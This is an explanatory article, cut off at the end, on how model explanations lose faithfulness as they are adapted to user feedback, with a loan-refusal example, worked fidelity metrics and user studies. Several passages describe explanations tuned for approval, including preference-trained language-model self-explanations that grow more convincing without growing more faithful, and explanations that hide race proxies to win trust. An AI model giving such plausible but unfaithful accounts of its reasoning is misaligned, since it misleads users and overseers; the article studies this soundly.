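# Faithfulness of model explanations under repeated adaptation to user feedback

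## Explanations, faithfulness and the feedback loop

An explanation of an AI model's output gives a person an account of why the model produced that output. In many systems, the person can say what they do not understand or accept, and the system changes the explanation in response. Each such change is an adaptation, and each cycle of showing the explanation, receiving feedback and changing it is a round. Rounds repeat until the person is satisfied. Adaptation can make an explanation clearer and more relevant, but it can also reduce the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model produced its output.

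A bank might use a machine-learning model to score loan applications. The model refuses an applicant, and the bank's explanation software lists postcode as the largest influence, with income considerably less important. The loan officer objects that nobody turns a customer down over an address, so the reason must be income. In response to her feedback, the software first moves postcode down the list, then puts income at the top, and she signs the refusal letter. Neither the model nor its decision has changed. If low earners in the region tend to live in the same few postcodes, the final explanation will also fit most of the model's other refusals, which makes the substitution hard to spot.

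CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official interpretation of its rule on notices of refused credit, requires that a lender's stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness (the comment's example is the age of a car). European law requires explanations to be both accurate and intelligible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, states that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way the person can understand.

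### Forms of explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. For the refused loan, the numbers might be −0.40 for postcode, −0.15 for income and +0.05 for years in current job.

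Such numbers often come from a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, by deleting words) and records the model's output for each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they need to hold only for inputs close to the original. A feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere. Other surrogates imitate the whole model, for instance with the rule "refuse if the postcode is on this list and income is below £30,000".

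A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and is told that the bank would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, but not how the model works internally. Several counterfactuals can be true of one refusal, since a higher income and a different address might each have been enough.

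Language models add the self-explanation, a model's own written account of why it gave an answer. For example, a chatbot that advised against a loan might write, when asked why, that the applicant's income would not cover the repayments. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, distinguish between self-explanations that give step-by-step reasoning, list the important words in the input, or offer a counterfactual. A chatbot's list of important words can look exactly like a feature attribution, but it isn't based on any measurement. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that the model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran, and they doubt that the explanation comes from genuine introspection.

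### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In practice, readers often judge plausibility by how well an explanation agrees with what they already believe, so it varies between readers. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a patient even though a doctor would notice its flawed reasoning.

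An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, like the officer's third version, or faithful but implausible. In an example of the second kind, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94% on held-out messages, yet LIME showed that one prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation looked absurd, but it exposed a fault in the classifier. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accident of the data that would not carry over to other text. Adapting this explanation until it looked sensible would have hidden the fault.

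A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because people act on it without checking it, while an odd one, faithful or not, at least invites a check. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The loan applicant, told nothing about her postcode, may spend a year raising her income, apply again from the same address and be refused again. The model may also be using her postcode in a way the bank would not defend in public. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, point out that features such as US zip codes can allow a model to reconstruct a person's race. If the explanation leaves out the postcode, people have no reason to check for this.

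Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical criterion, which is that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better able to guess the model's answers to similar cases. The loan officer would fail this test because she believes that income decided the case. She would expect a better-paid applicant from the same street to get the loan, but the model might well refuse that applicant too. Researchers use criteria like this to design tests that produce fidelity scores. These scores approximate faithfulness, and different tests can give conflicting scores.

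Completeness is how much of what influenced the output an explanation covers. An explanation can be true and still omit most of those influences. The CFPB accepts some omissions, remarking that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but it does not let a lender leave out any principal reason for the refusal.

Even a faithful explanation can leave its reader with a false belief. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second component makes a prediction from those words alone. Because the prediction has no other input, the selected words would normally count as a faithful explanation. But the selector could encode the answer in the number of commas it passes on or the position of the words, while a reader naturally assumes that the predictor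 relied on their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg trained separate classifiers on the pattern of selection alone, with the words removed, and these predicted the systems' decisions better than chance. They note that this shows the predictor could have used the pattern but does not prove that it did.

### What happens in a round

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) classifies interactive systems partly by the kind of explanation they show, the kind of correction the user can make, and how the system incorporates it. Its opening example is EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into categories such as work and personal. EluciDebug shows which words pushed a message towards a category and by how much. The user can raise or lower the importance of any word, and the program adjusts the classifier's weights accordingly. This repeats until the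 user is happy with the result.

Most systems accept vague feedback, such as a user saying they don't understand an explanation. The usual remedy is to simplify the explanation, which makes it less faithful to the model. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) describes fitting a decision tree forty levels deep and then removing everything below the tenth level so that a person can read it. Herman calls an explanation descriptive when it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive when it is less faithful than that in order to suit the reader. By this definition the shortened tree is persuasive, even though nobody intended to mislead.

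Disbelief is harder to interpret, because "I do not believe it" can mean two things. The loan officer may doubt that the model relies on postcode, in which case someone should check the explanation against the model. Or she may accept that it does but think it should not, which is a complaint about the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's account, people who dispute highlighted text are complaining about the model, either that it wrongly ignored a passage or that the highlighted words should have led to a different outcome. Software that receives only a thumbs-down cannot distinguish these cases, and altering the explanation is the wrong response to a justified complaint about the model.

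A user can also say what matters to them. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation can help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. If a loan applicant cannot move house, a counterfactual about her address does little to help her get the loan, but it is useful if she wants to challenge the refusal.

### Four things that can change

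*Processing, Priming, Probing*, a workshop paper, sorts human interventions into changes to the finished explanation, adjustments made beforehand within a fixed method, and new methods designed under human supervision. For faithfulness, it is more useful to ask whether a round of feedback changed the explanation's content, the choice among several explanations, the wording, or the model itself. Any of these changes could give the loan officer a letter that cites income, but the letter would not be equally true in each case.

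If the software changes the content, it lowers the number for postcode and raises the number for income, but the model does not change. The explanation is then less faithful unless the officer knows something about the model that the software missed, and her objection alone does not show that she does.

In choosing, by contrast, the software holds a candidate set, several explanations of the same output, and the officer's feedback decides which one the applicant sees. The bank can also set a fidelity threshold, the lowest fidelity (or highest error) at which an explanation may still be shown. Honest methods can produce different results. For example, the CFPB permits a lender to pick its reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can put different factors first. If a higher income really would have secured the loan,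 a counterfactual about income is true, and choosing it makes the explanation less complete but no less accurate. Under the American rule, however, the letter cannot omit the postcode if it was a principal reason.

Repeated rewording can change what an explanation claims. After one complaint, "postcode" might become "credit conditions in your area", and after another, "your financial circumstances". Each change looks like a paraphrase, but the final version makes a claim about the applicant rather than her address. Herrewijnen and colleagues see value in having language models put technical explanations into plain words, but they cite evidence that the resulting narratives can over-interpret a faithful explanation, omit parts of it or invent causal claims, and they call for a verification step after the rewriting.

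Finally, the bank could change the model so that it relies on income and gives postcode no weight, much as EluciDebug adjusts its classifier. An explanation that lists income would then be faithful to the new model. It would still misdescribe the earlier refusal, which came from the old model, so the bank would have to score the application again. Language models are more complicated because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation. Developers use preference optimisation to train these models to produce responses that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. If the scored responses include self-explanations, training may make them more convincing without making them more faithful. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the demand for user-friendly explanations may already be reducing faithfulness in this way.

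### What approval measures

The loan officer sees the application, the decision and the explanation, but not the model's computation. If she could follow the computation, she would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness at all and that their judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, because an engineer who knows that the model never receives a postcode can correctly reject an explanation that lists one. But such knowledge comes from outside the explanation, and most users have little of it. Their approval measures plausibility directly, and faithfulness only to the extent that their beliefs about the model are correct.

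Better decisions by users would not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight was false. Real explanations can also make users trust a model far more than they would if they saw the model itself. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, 9.1% of the law students who saw the actual bail model were willing to trust it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and included the criminal-record features they wanted.

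Repetition makes this worse because the user's rating becomes a target. If the system keeps producing versions until the user accepts one, the last version will be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and the user's beliefs determine where the process stops. Herman warned of the same effect in research, where, past a certain point, explanations score higher in human evaluation for resembling a user's mistaken picture of the model, even as they become less faithful. Measuring faithfulness separately in every round would be a safeguard, but researchers, like users, cannot directly observe the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

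## How faithfulness and plausibility are scored

Most fidelity tests change the input and measure how the output changes. They reduce the output to one number, s(x), which rises with the model's support for its decision. For a classifier, s(x) is usually the probability of the class the model chose for the original input x.

A model simple enough to check by hand shows how the tests work. Suppose the bank's model uses three features, each expressed in units above the average applicant: the default rate in the applicant's postcode, the shortfall in her income, and her years in her current job. Its refusal score is

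s(x) = 0.40 × postcode risk + 0.15 × income shortfall − 0.05 × years in job

The refused applicant is one unit above average on all three features, so her score is 0.50, while an average applicant scores 0. A faithful feature attribution for her is (0.40, 0.15, −0.05). These are the earlier example's numbers with their signs reversed, because they now count towards refusal. The loan officer's preferred version swaps the first two numbers: (0.15, 0.40, −0.05).

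### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the total fall in the score after each step. Removing a feature usually means replacing it with a neutral value, such as the average income. If the ranking is right, the score falls early, so a larger average fall indicates higher fidelity. Removing the applicant's postcode first lowers her score by 0.40, and removing her income as well brings the total fall to 0.55, so the average over the two steps is 0.475. If income is removed first, as in the officer's order, the falls are 0.15 and 0.55, and the average is 0.35.

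An insertion test starts from the neutral input (for an image, often a blurred copy) and restores the features in ranked order. The score should now rise early. It reaches 0.40 and then 0.55 with the original ranking, compared with 0.15 and then 0.55 with the officer's.

Two related tests take a set of selected features, R, and ignore any order within it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them as follows:

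comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the decision depended on R, while low sufficiency means that R alone is enough to support the decision. Testers usually apply these tests to a feature attribution by taking the few features with the largest numbers as R. If they take two, R is postcode and income for both the original explanation and the officer's. Both explanations then get a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of −0.05, so neither test detects the swap.

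Deletion can also produce inputs unlike the training data, such as a sentence full of gaps. The score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. Some tests therefore change features slightly instead of removing them. Others retrain the model without the features, but this tests a new model rather than the one that made the decision.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the numbers in an explanation. Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. The tester draws a random perturbation I, which is a list of amounts to subtract from the features, and compares the change in score that the explanation e predicts with the change that occurs:

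INFD(e) = E[(e·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here e·I is the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted from its feature, and E is the average over many perturbations. A perfect explanation scores 0, and higher values are worse.

For a linear model, s(x) = w·x, the formula becomes much simpler. The actual change in the score is

s(x) − s(x − I) = w·x − w·(x − I) = w·I

so the error in the prediction is e·I − w·I, or (e − w)·I. Squaring this and averaging gives

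INFD(e) = E[((e − w)·I)²] = (e − w)ᵀ E[I Iᵀ] (e − w)

The matrix E[I Iᵀ] is the second moment of the perturbations. It contains the average product of every pair of components of I. If each component has an average square of 1 and the products of different components average 0, this matrix is the identity, and

INFD(e) = ‖e − w‖²

Infidelity is then the squared distance between the explanation and the model's true weights, and only w itself scores 0.

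The officer's version differs from w by −0.25 on postcode and +0.25 on income, so its infidelity is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. A direct calculation gives the same answer. If a separate coin toss sets each component of I to +1 or −1, the second moment is the identity. When the tosses for postcode and income match, the two errors cancel, and when they differ, the total error is +0.5 or −0.5. The squared error is therefore 0 half the time and 0.25 the other half, which averages 0.125.

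The result depends heavily on the choice of perturbations. Suppose the tester wants realistic applicants. Low earners tend to live in the riskier postcodes, so the tester moves postcode risk and income shortfall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The infidelity of the officer's version drops to 0.125 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0125, a tenth of its former value, although the model and the explanation have not changed. With a correlation of 1 it would be 0, because no perturbation would separate the two features. Independent perturbations expose the swap, but only by testing the model on applicants who rarely exist.

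Infidelity is also sensitive to scale. Doubling every number in the faithful attribution gives (0.80, 0.30, −0.10), which has an infidelity of 0.185, worse than the officer's swap. Yet the doubled version has every feature in the right order and proportion, and its deletion and insertion scores do not change. It also scores better than the officer's version on faithfulness correlation, a test that removes random sets of features and correlates the fall in the score with the sum of those features' attributions. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the doubled version gets a perfect 1 and the officer's version about 0.39.

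### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

When the explanation is a surrogate, the tester can run it alongside the model and compare their outputs. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, turned this comparison into a measure they call the F-score:

F-score = (nearby points where the outputs match) ÷ (nearby points sampled)

The nearby points are altered copies of the input, as in LIME. For numerical outputs, two values match if they differ by less than a tolerance the tester chooses. If the model gives a refusal probability of 0.62 and the surrogate gives 0.55, they match at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.05. The F-score runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean higher fidelity. Han and colleagues wanted a single number that people outside machine learning could interpret, though in their user study they assigned F-scores to invented explanations rather than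 measuring them.

A high F-score does not prove that the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. The officer's income explanation could score highly wherever low incomes and risky postcodes are correlated.

### Tests for explanations in words

Testers evaluate a self-explanation by altering the input and reading what the model then writes, since the explanation has no numbers to compare or features to delete. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) describes a test that inserts an adjective or adverb at a random place in the input. If the answer changes, the inserted word presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a loan for an applicant who rents a flat but advises against it when the text says she rents a small flat. If it explains the new answer by citing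 only her income, the explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the word "small".

Testers check step-by-step reasoning in a similar way. They plant a cue, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers, and when it changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes the objection that a model may leave out an influential cue because its reasoning budget is limited. The explanation would then be incomplete but not necessarily false.

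The inserted-word test has more basic flaws. A model that copies the whole input into its explanation gets a nearly perfect score because it mentions every inserted word. The test checks only whether the word appears, so an explanation can pass while misdescribing the word's effect. And if the insertion does not change the answer, the test counts the explanation as faithful, although this shows only that the model is hard to disturb. Yeo and colleagues found that this happened in 10% to 70% of cases for models trained to follow instructions. A later version of the test partly addresses the problem by measuring shifts in the answers' probabilities, which can change even when the answer doesn't.

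Another objection is that all these tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, and don't show that the same computation produced both. Yeo and colleagues responded with a test based on activation patching. They run the model on the original input and store its internal states, then run it on an edited input that should reverse the answer. They copy one stored state into the second run, at one word and one layer, and measure how much of the original output's probability returns. Repeating this for every word and layer gives a map of the states that influenced the answer. They make a second map for the explanation in the same way. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which can range from −1 to 1.

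This test uses the model's internals but does not check whether what the explanation states is true. In one of the paper's examples, the model is given a sentence about two girls decorating a tree in a room with blue curtains and has to decide whether the sentence implies that the curtains are red. It correctly answers no, but its explanation falsely states that the sentence gives no information about the curtains' colour. The explanation still scores 0.74. Similar maps show that the answer and the explanation drew on similar parts of the input, but the explanation can still be wrong about those parts.

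### Why fidelity scores disagree

In the bank's additive model, removing a feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank explanations in the same order. The two rankings can differ when features interact. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model that gives an input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, computing both metrics from each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

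| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations does best on one test. The perturbations here remove one feature at a time, each with probability 1/4, so infidelity is a quarter of the squared distance between an explanation and the drops in score from removing each feature alone. The first explanation matches all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1, whereas features 3 and 4 on their own produce 6. Feature 1 affects the score a great deal when the others are present but very little without them.

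Shanklin and colleagues argue that each such test exactly defines a different quantity, so the tests are not noisy measurements of the same one. A feature attribution does not specify whether to read its numbers as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few important features. The selected features could in turn be those necessary for the decision or those sufficient to support it. On this view, the right test depends on what people will use the explanation for. The argument covers tests that probe a fixed model through its inputs, and they accept that disagreement can also come from poor approximation of an agreed test.

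Their case study of credit notices shows how hard the choice can be. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons given for a refusal. These values divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's among the factors. Each factor gets its average effect over every order in which the factors could switch from one applicant's values to the other's. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors get 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use contained an error, the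 notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one alone is corrected would fix this case but fail when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a general rule for interactions, but they argue that the applicant used for comparison should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why this application fell short.

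Developers who choose a faithfulness test after seeing the adapted explanations can often find one that those explanations pass. They therefore need to choose the test, the neutral values and the perturbations before the first round of feedback, and keep them unchanged.

Scores can also disagree because they average over different cases. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in a surrogate. Fidelity error is its average error over the whole neighbourhood of the input. Relevance error is the average difference between the output being explained and the model's outputs for only those nearby cases that meet the explanation's conditions. In their example, the explanation for an approved loan is that the applicant earns at least 65,000 and has debts of at most 30% of income. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

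A surrogate can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose an explanation gives four yes-or-no conditions for a refusal, and the surrogate refuses everyone who meets all four and accepts everyone else. Out of 1,600 applicants sampled uniformly, about 100 will meet all four conditions. If the model refuses only 40 of those 100 but accepts 1,440 of the other 1,500, the surrogate matches it in 1,480 cases, an F-score of 0.925. But the surrogate is wrong about 60% of the applicants the explanation describes. A surrogate that accepted everyone would match the model in 1,500 cases and score slightly higher, at 0.9375, even though it would wrongly accept the applicant whose refusal is being explained.

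Koriche and colleagues exclude surrogates of the second kind by requiring anchoring, which means that the surrogate must reproduce the model's output exactly for the case being explained. For an anchored linear surrogate, they prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

where k is the largest number of features the explanation may use and σ controls how closely the sampled cases cluster around the original. The proof relies on the fact that errors within the described region are part of the total error, so they can be large only if the region contains a small share of the samples. With five features and uniform sampling (σ = 0), the multiplier is 32, and a fidelity error of 0.02 allows a relevance error as high as 0.64. At σ = 3 the multiplier is about 1.3, and the same fidelity error guarantees a relevance error below 0.03.

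The bound holds in only one direction, since an explanation can be right about the region it describes and still have a large fidelity error because it is wrong elsewhere. The bound also does not cover LIME, whose surrogates need not be anchored. Koriche and colleagues report that LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods but consistently did worse on relevance. Developers nevertheless tend to minimise fidelity error because sampling can estimate it with little computation, whereas finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks.

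Tests of self-explanations also give conflicting results. Yeo and colleagues compared two Gemma 2 chat models from Google, with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, on a task about statements that contradict common sense. The larger model scored higher on the inserted-word test (81 against 28, with all scores multiplied by 100) and on Causal Faithfulness (51 against 44). The smaller model scored higher (98 against 76) on a third test, which compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer and for the explanation. Yeo and colleagues distrust the third test because computing Shapley values involves unnatural combinations of words, but they were also proposing a competing test.

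*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports experiments in which training a language model to do better on one test of its reasoning did not consistently improve its results on the others.

### Plausibility scores

Plausibility scores do not involve running the model. For highlighted text, researchers often ask annotators to mark the words that justify an answer and then measure the overlap. If R is the set of words the explanation highlights and H is the set the annotators marked, a common score is

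overlap = 2 × |R ∩ H| ÷ (|R| + |H|)

This is the F1 score, which is unrelated to the F-score above. If an explanation highlights five words and annotators marked four, with three words in common, its score is (2 × 3) ÷ (5 + 4), or about 0.67.

Annotators mark what they consider good evidence for the answer, not what they think the model used, and researchers usually merge their marks into one reference. That reference may not match any annotator's view. Suppose one loan officer marks income and debts, a second marks income and years in job, and a third marks debts and years in job. A majority vote on each feature selects all three features, which none of the officers did. Even when the reference matches most annotators, the person using the system may disagree with them. An explanation could then move closer to the reference while becoming less convincing to that person.

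Han and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well the highlighted features fit prior knowledge. Unlike monarchs, viceroy butterflies have a horizontal line on their hindwings, so a highlight on that line is aligned, but only someone who knows this difference will recognize the alignment.

A more personal measure asks the user to rank the features and compares her ranking with the explanation's. Kendall's tau does this by going through every pair of features:

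τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

The plausibility score ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the loan officer ranks income first, years in job second and postcode last. The original explanation ranks postcode first, income second and years in job last, so it agrees with her on one of three pairs and scores −1/3. Swapping postcode and income raises the score to 1/3 but also raises infidelity from 0 to 0.125.

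This score measures agreement with this user, but it ignores the size and sign of the influences and how sure she is of her ranking. She may also rank the features by how much they ought to matter rather than how much she thinks they do. If she ranks them after seeing the explanation, the explanation may have influenced her ranking. Asking her beforehand avoids this, although her beliefs may still change legitimately as she learns about the model.

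People can rate explanations in any form. They commonly score written explanations for qualities such as clarity, coherence, informativeness and helpfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers often collect ratings for only a small subset of the explanations because rating takes time and money. The raters are usually not the eventual users. An average over several qualities can also rise because the prose became smoother, even if the reasons are no more believable.

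Language models can replace human raters at a much lower cost. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its agreement with six statements about each explanation, scoring −1 for disagreement, 0 for neutral and 1 for agreement, for a total between −6 and 6. They averaged the results of three runs. One statement was "This explanation of how the AI model works is accurate". The prompt contained the question, the possible answers, the model's answer and explanation, and some reference explanations, but nothing about the model's internal computation. GPT-4o could therefore judge whether the explanation was sensible and resembled the references, but had no basis for judging whether the explanation described the model accurately.

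Yeo and colleagues justify using a language model by citing earlier evidence that its preferences correlate strongly with human ones. That evidence supports using the model in place of typical raters, but not in place of a particular user whose beliefs it has not been given. They also found that plausibility and Causal Faithfulness rose together across their six models, though they urge caution because the sample is small. Even a reliable correlation across models would not show that making one model's explanation more convincing also makes it more faithful, because larger or better-trained models may do better on both measures.

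## What user feedback reveals about faithfulness

A user's reaction to an explanation is evidence of its faithfulness only if a less faithful explanation would have produced a different reaction. This is hard to establish in ordinary use because explanations differ in many ways at once. Researchers have therefore run experiments that control what the explanations contain, sometimes by inventing both the explanations and the AI model.

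### Trust when people can see a fidelity score

Han and colleagues varied faithfulness and agreement with prior knowledge separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image classifiers as if advising an organisation. Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region and an F-score, which participants had learned to interpret. The F-score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05), and the highlight fell either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant. The researchers also told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate, so accuracy gave them no reason to prefer one.

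Both groups learned to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, but only the students learned to tell male monarchs from females. Neither group was taught about chest X-rays, but the doctors could use their own training to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung. Each group was therefore the experts in one task and the laypeople in another.

Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). Among experts, a highlight in the right place raised the average answer by 0.95 to 1.81 points, and all eight comparisons were statistically significant. A high F-score changed the average by between −0.11 and 0.82 points, and none of those eight comparisons was significant. Even when the F-score was so low that the highlight revealed almost nothing about the model, experts rated the model at least 0.95 points higher if the highlight matched their knowledge. One doctor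 wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats".

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is thin, since only one of the four comparisons was significant. For students looking at X-rays, a high F-score raised trust by just 0.32 points when the highlight was in the right place and 0.09 when it was not. (With 36 tests, the corrected significance threshold should be about 0.0014. The paper prints 0.0001, at which the one significant result for laypeople and three of those for experts would fail.)

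Laypeople who responded to faithfulness were relying on the F-score they were shown. Without it, neither group could have told a faithful highlight from an unfaithful one. These results suggest that experts may pay little attention to a fidelity score even when they can see one, yet a bank would naturally ask experienced loan officers for feedback on its explanations.

### Explanations fitted to the user

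Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, fitted the explanations to each of their 167 participants, whereas Han and colleagues showed everyone the same ones. The three tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether someone would like to date a person again.

Participants first made decisions without help so the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main phase, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The researchers left the predictions unchanged but altered the explanations by mixing the AI's criteria with the participant's own. Participants did not know about the mixing. Their share was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, with ten cases at each level.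 At 100%, the explanation described how the participant made such decisions, not how the AI did.

In the income task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when their own share of the explanation was 75% or higher than when the explanation was unaltered. The same happened in the dating task, where agreement rose even at 25%. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most clearly at 75% and above. A system that recorded only decisions about defendants would therefore have detected no effect, even though user ratings would have suggested that the explanations had improved.

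More agreement is not necessarily harmful, because an AI may be right more often than its user. But the predictions here were the same at every level, so the extra agreement came from the explanation's resemblance to the user, not from better advice. Yang and colleagues also found that this resemblance made participants more uniformly susceptible to influence, so developers probably cannot rely on a sceptical minority to expose the problem through low ratings.

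After the main phase, the researchers told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For the reoffending task, 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants accepted the practice more readily for the dating task but still expected to be told. When they gave their earlier ratings, participants assumed the explanations described the AI, so high satisfaction is not evidence that users would knowingly accept a less faithful explanation.

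Matching a user's reasons does not always win approval. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined which AI advisors people choose. When two advisors both recommended the decision that fit a participant's values, participants showed no detectable preference for the one whose reasons also matched those values. When asking for advice, people tended to prefer an advisor that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision, possibly because they wanted to hear an alternative. Matching reasons had more effect in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which may be because participants there were deciding whether to accept advice already given rather than choosing whom to consult.

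### How explanations change users' beliefs

A user's beliefs can also change from round to round. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured such changes in 153 property experts. The experts first estimated how much three attributes of a German flat (its city, whether it had a balcony, and its district's share of Green voters) raised or lowered its listing price per square metre. They then priced eight flats. Some worked unaided, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw explanations from SHAP, which uses Shapley values to give each attribute's contribution in euros. All the experts then stated their beliefs again without help.

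Experts who had seen explanations changed their estimates by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both gave the attribute's effect the same sign. They then estimated how much the explanation influenced the expert's later belief, where 0 means no influence and 1 means complete adoption.

| Experts' confidence in their earlier belief | Pull of a contradicting explanation | Pull of a confirming explanation |
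|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference for low-confidence beliefs was not statistically significant. Confident experts learned about as much as the others from explanations that supported them, but much less from explanations that did not.

An explanation adapted to a user's beliefs is likely to confirm them. If the bank's software lists income first because the loan officer believes income matters most, she may take this as independent evidence from a model trained on thousands of applications. She could then become more confident and less willing to accept a later explanation that lists postcode. Bauer and colleagues did not adapt explanations to users, so this remains an inference from their results. If it is right, a user's later approval partly reflects what she learned from earlier explanations, and a developer cannot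 treat it as new evidence that those explanations were accurate.

### Explanations of imaginary models

Plausible explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether each of ten old Eurovision entries had finished first or last. Participants then saw answers from a simulated AI, which was right half the time, and could change their own. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

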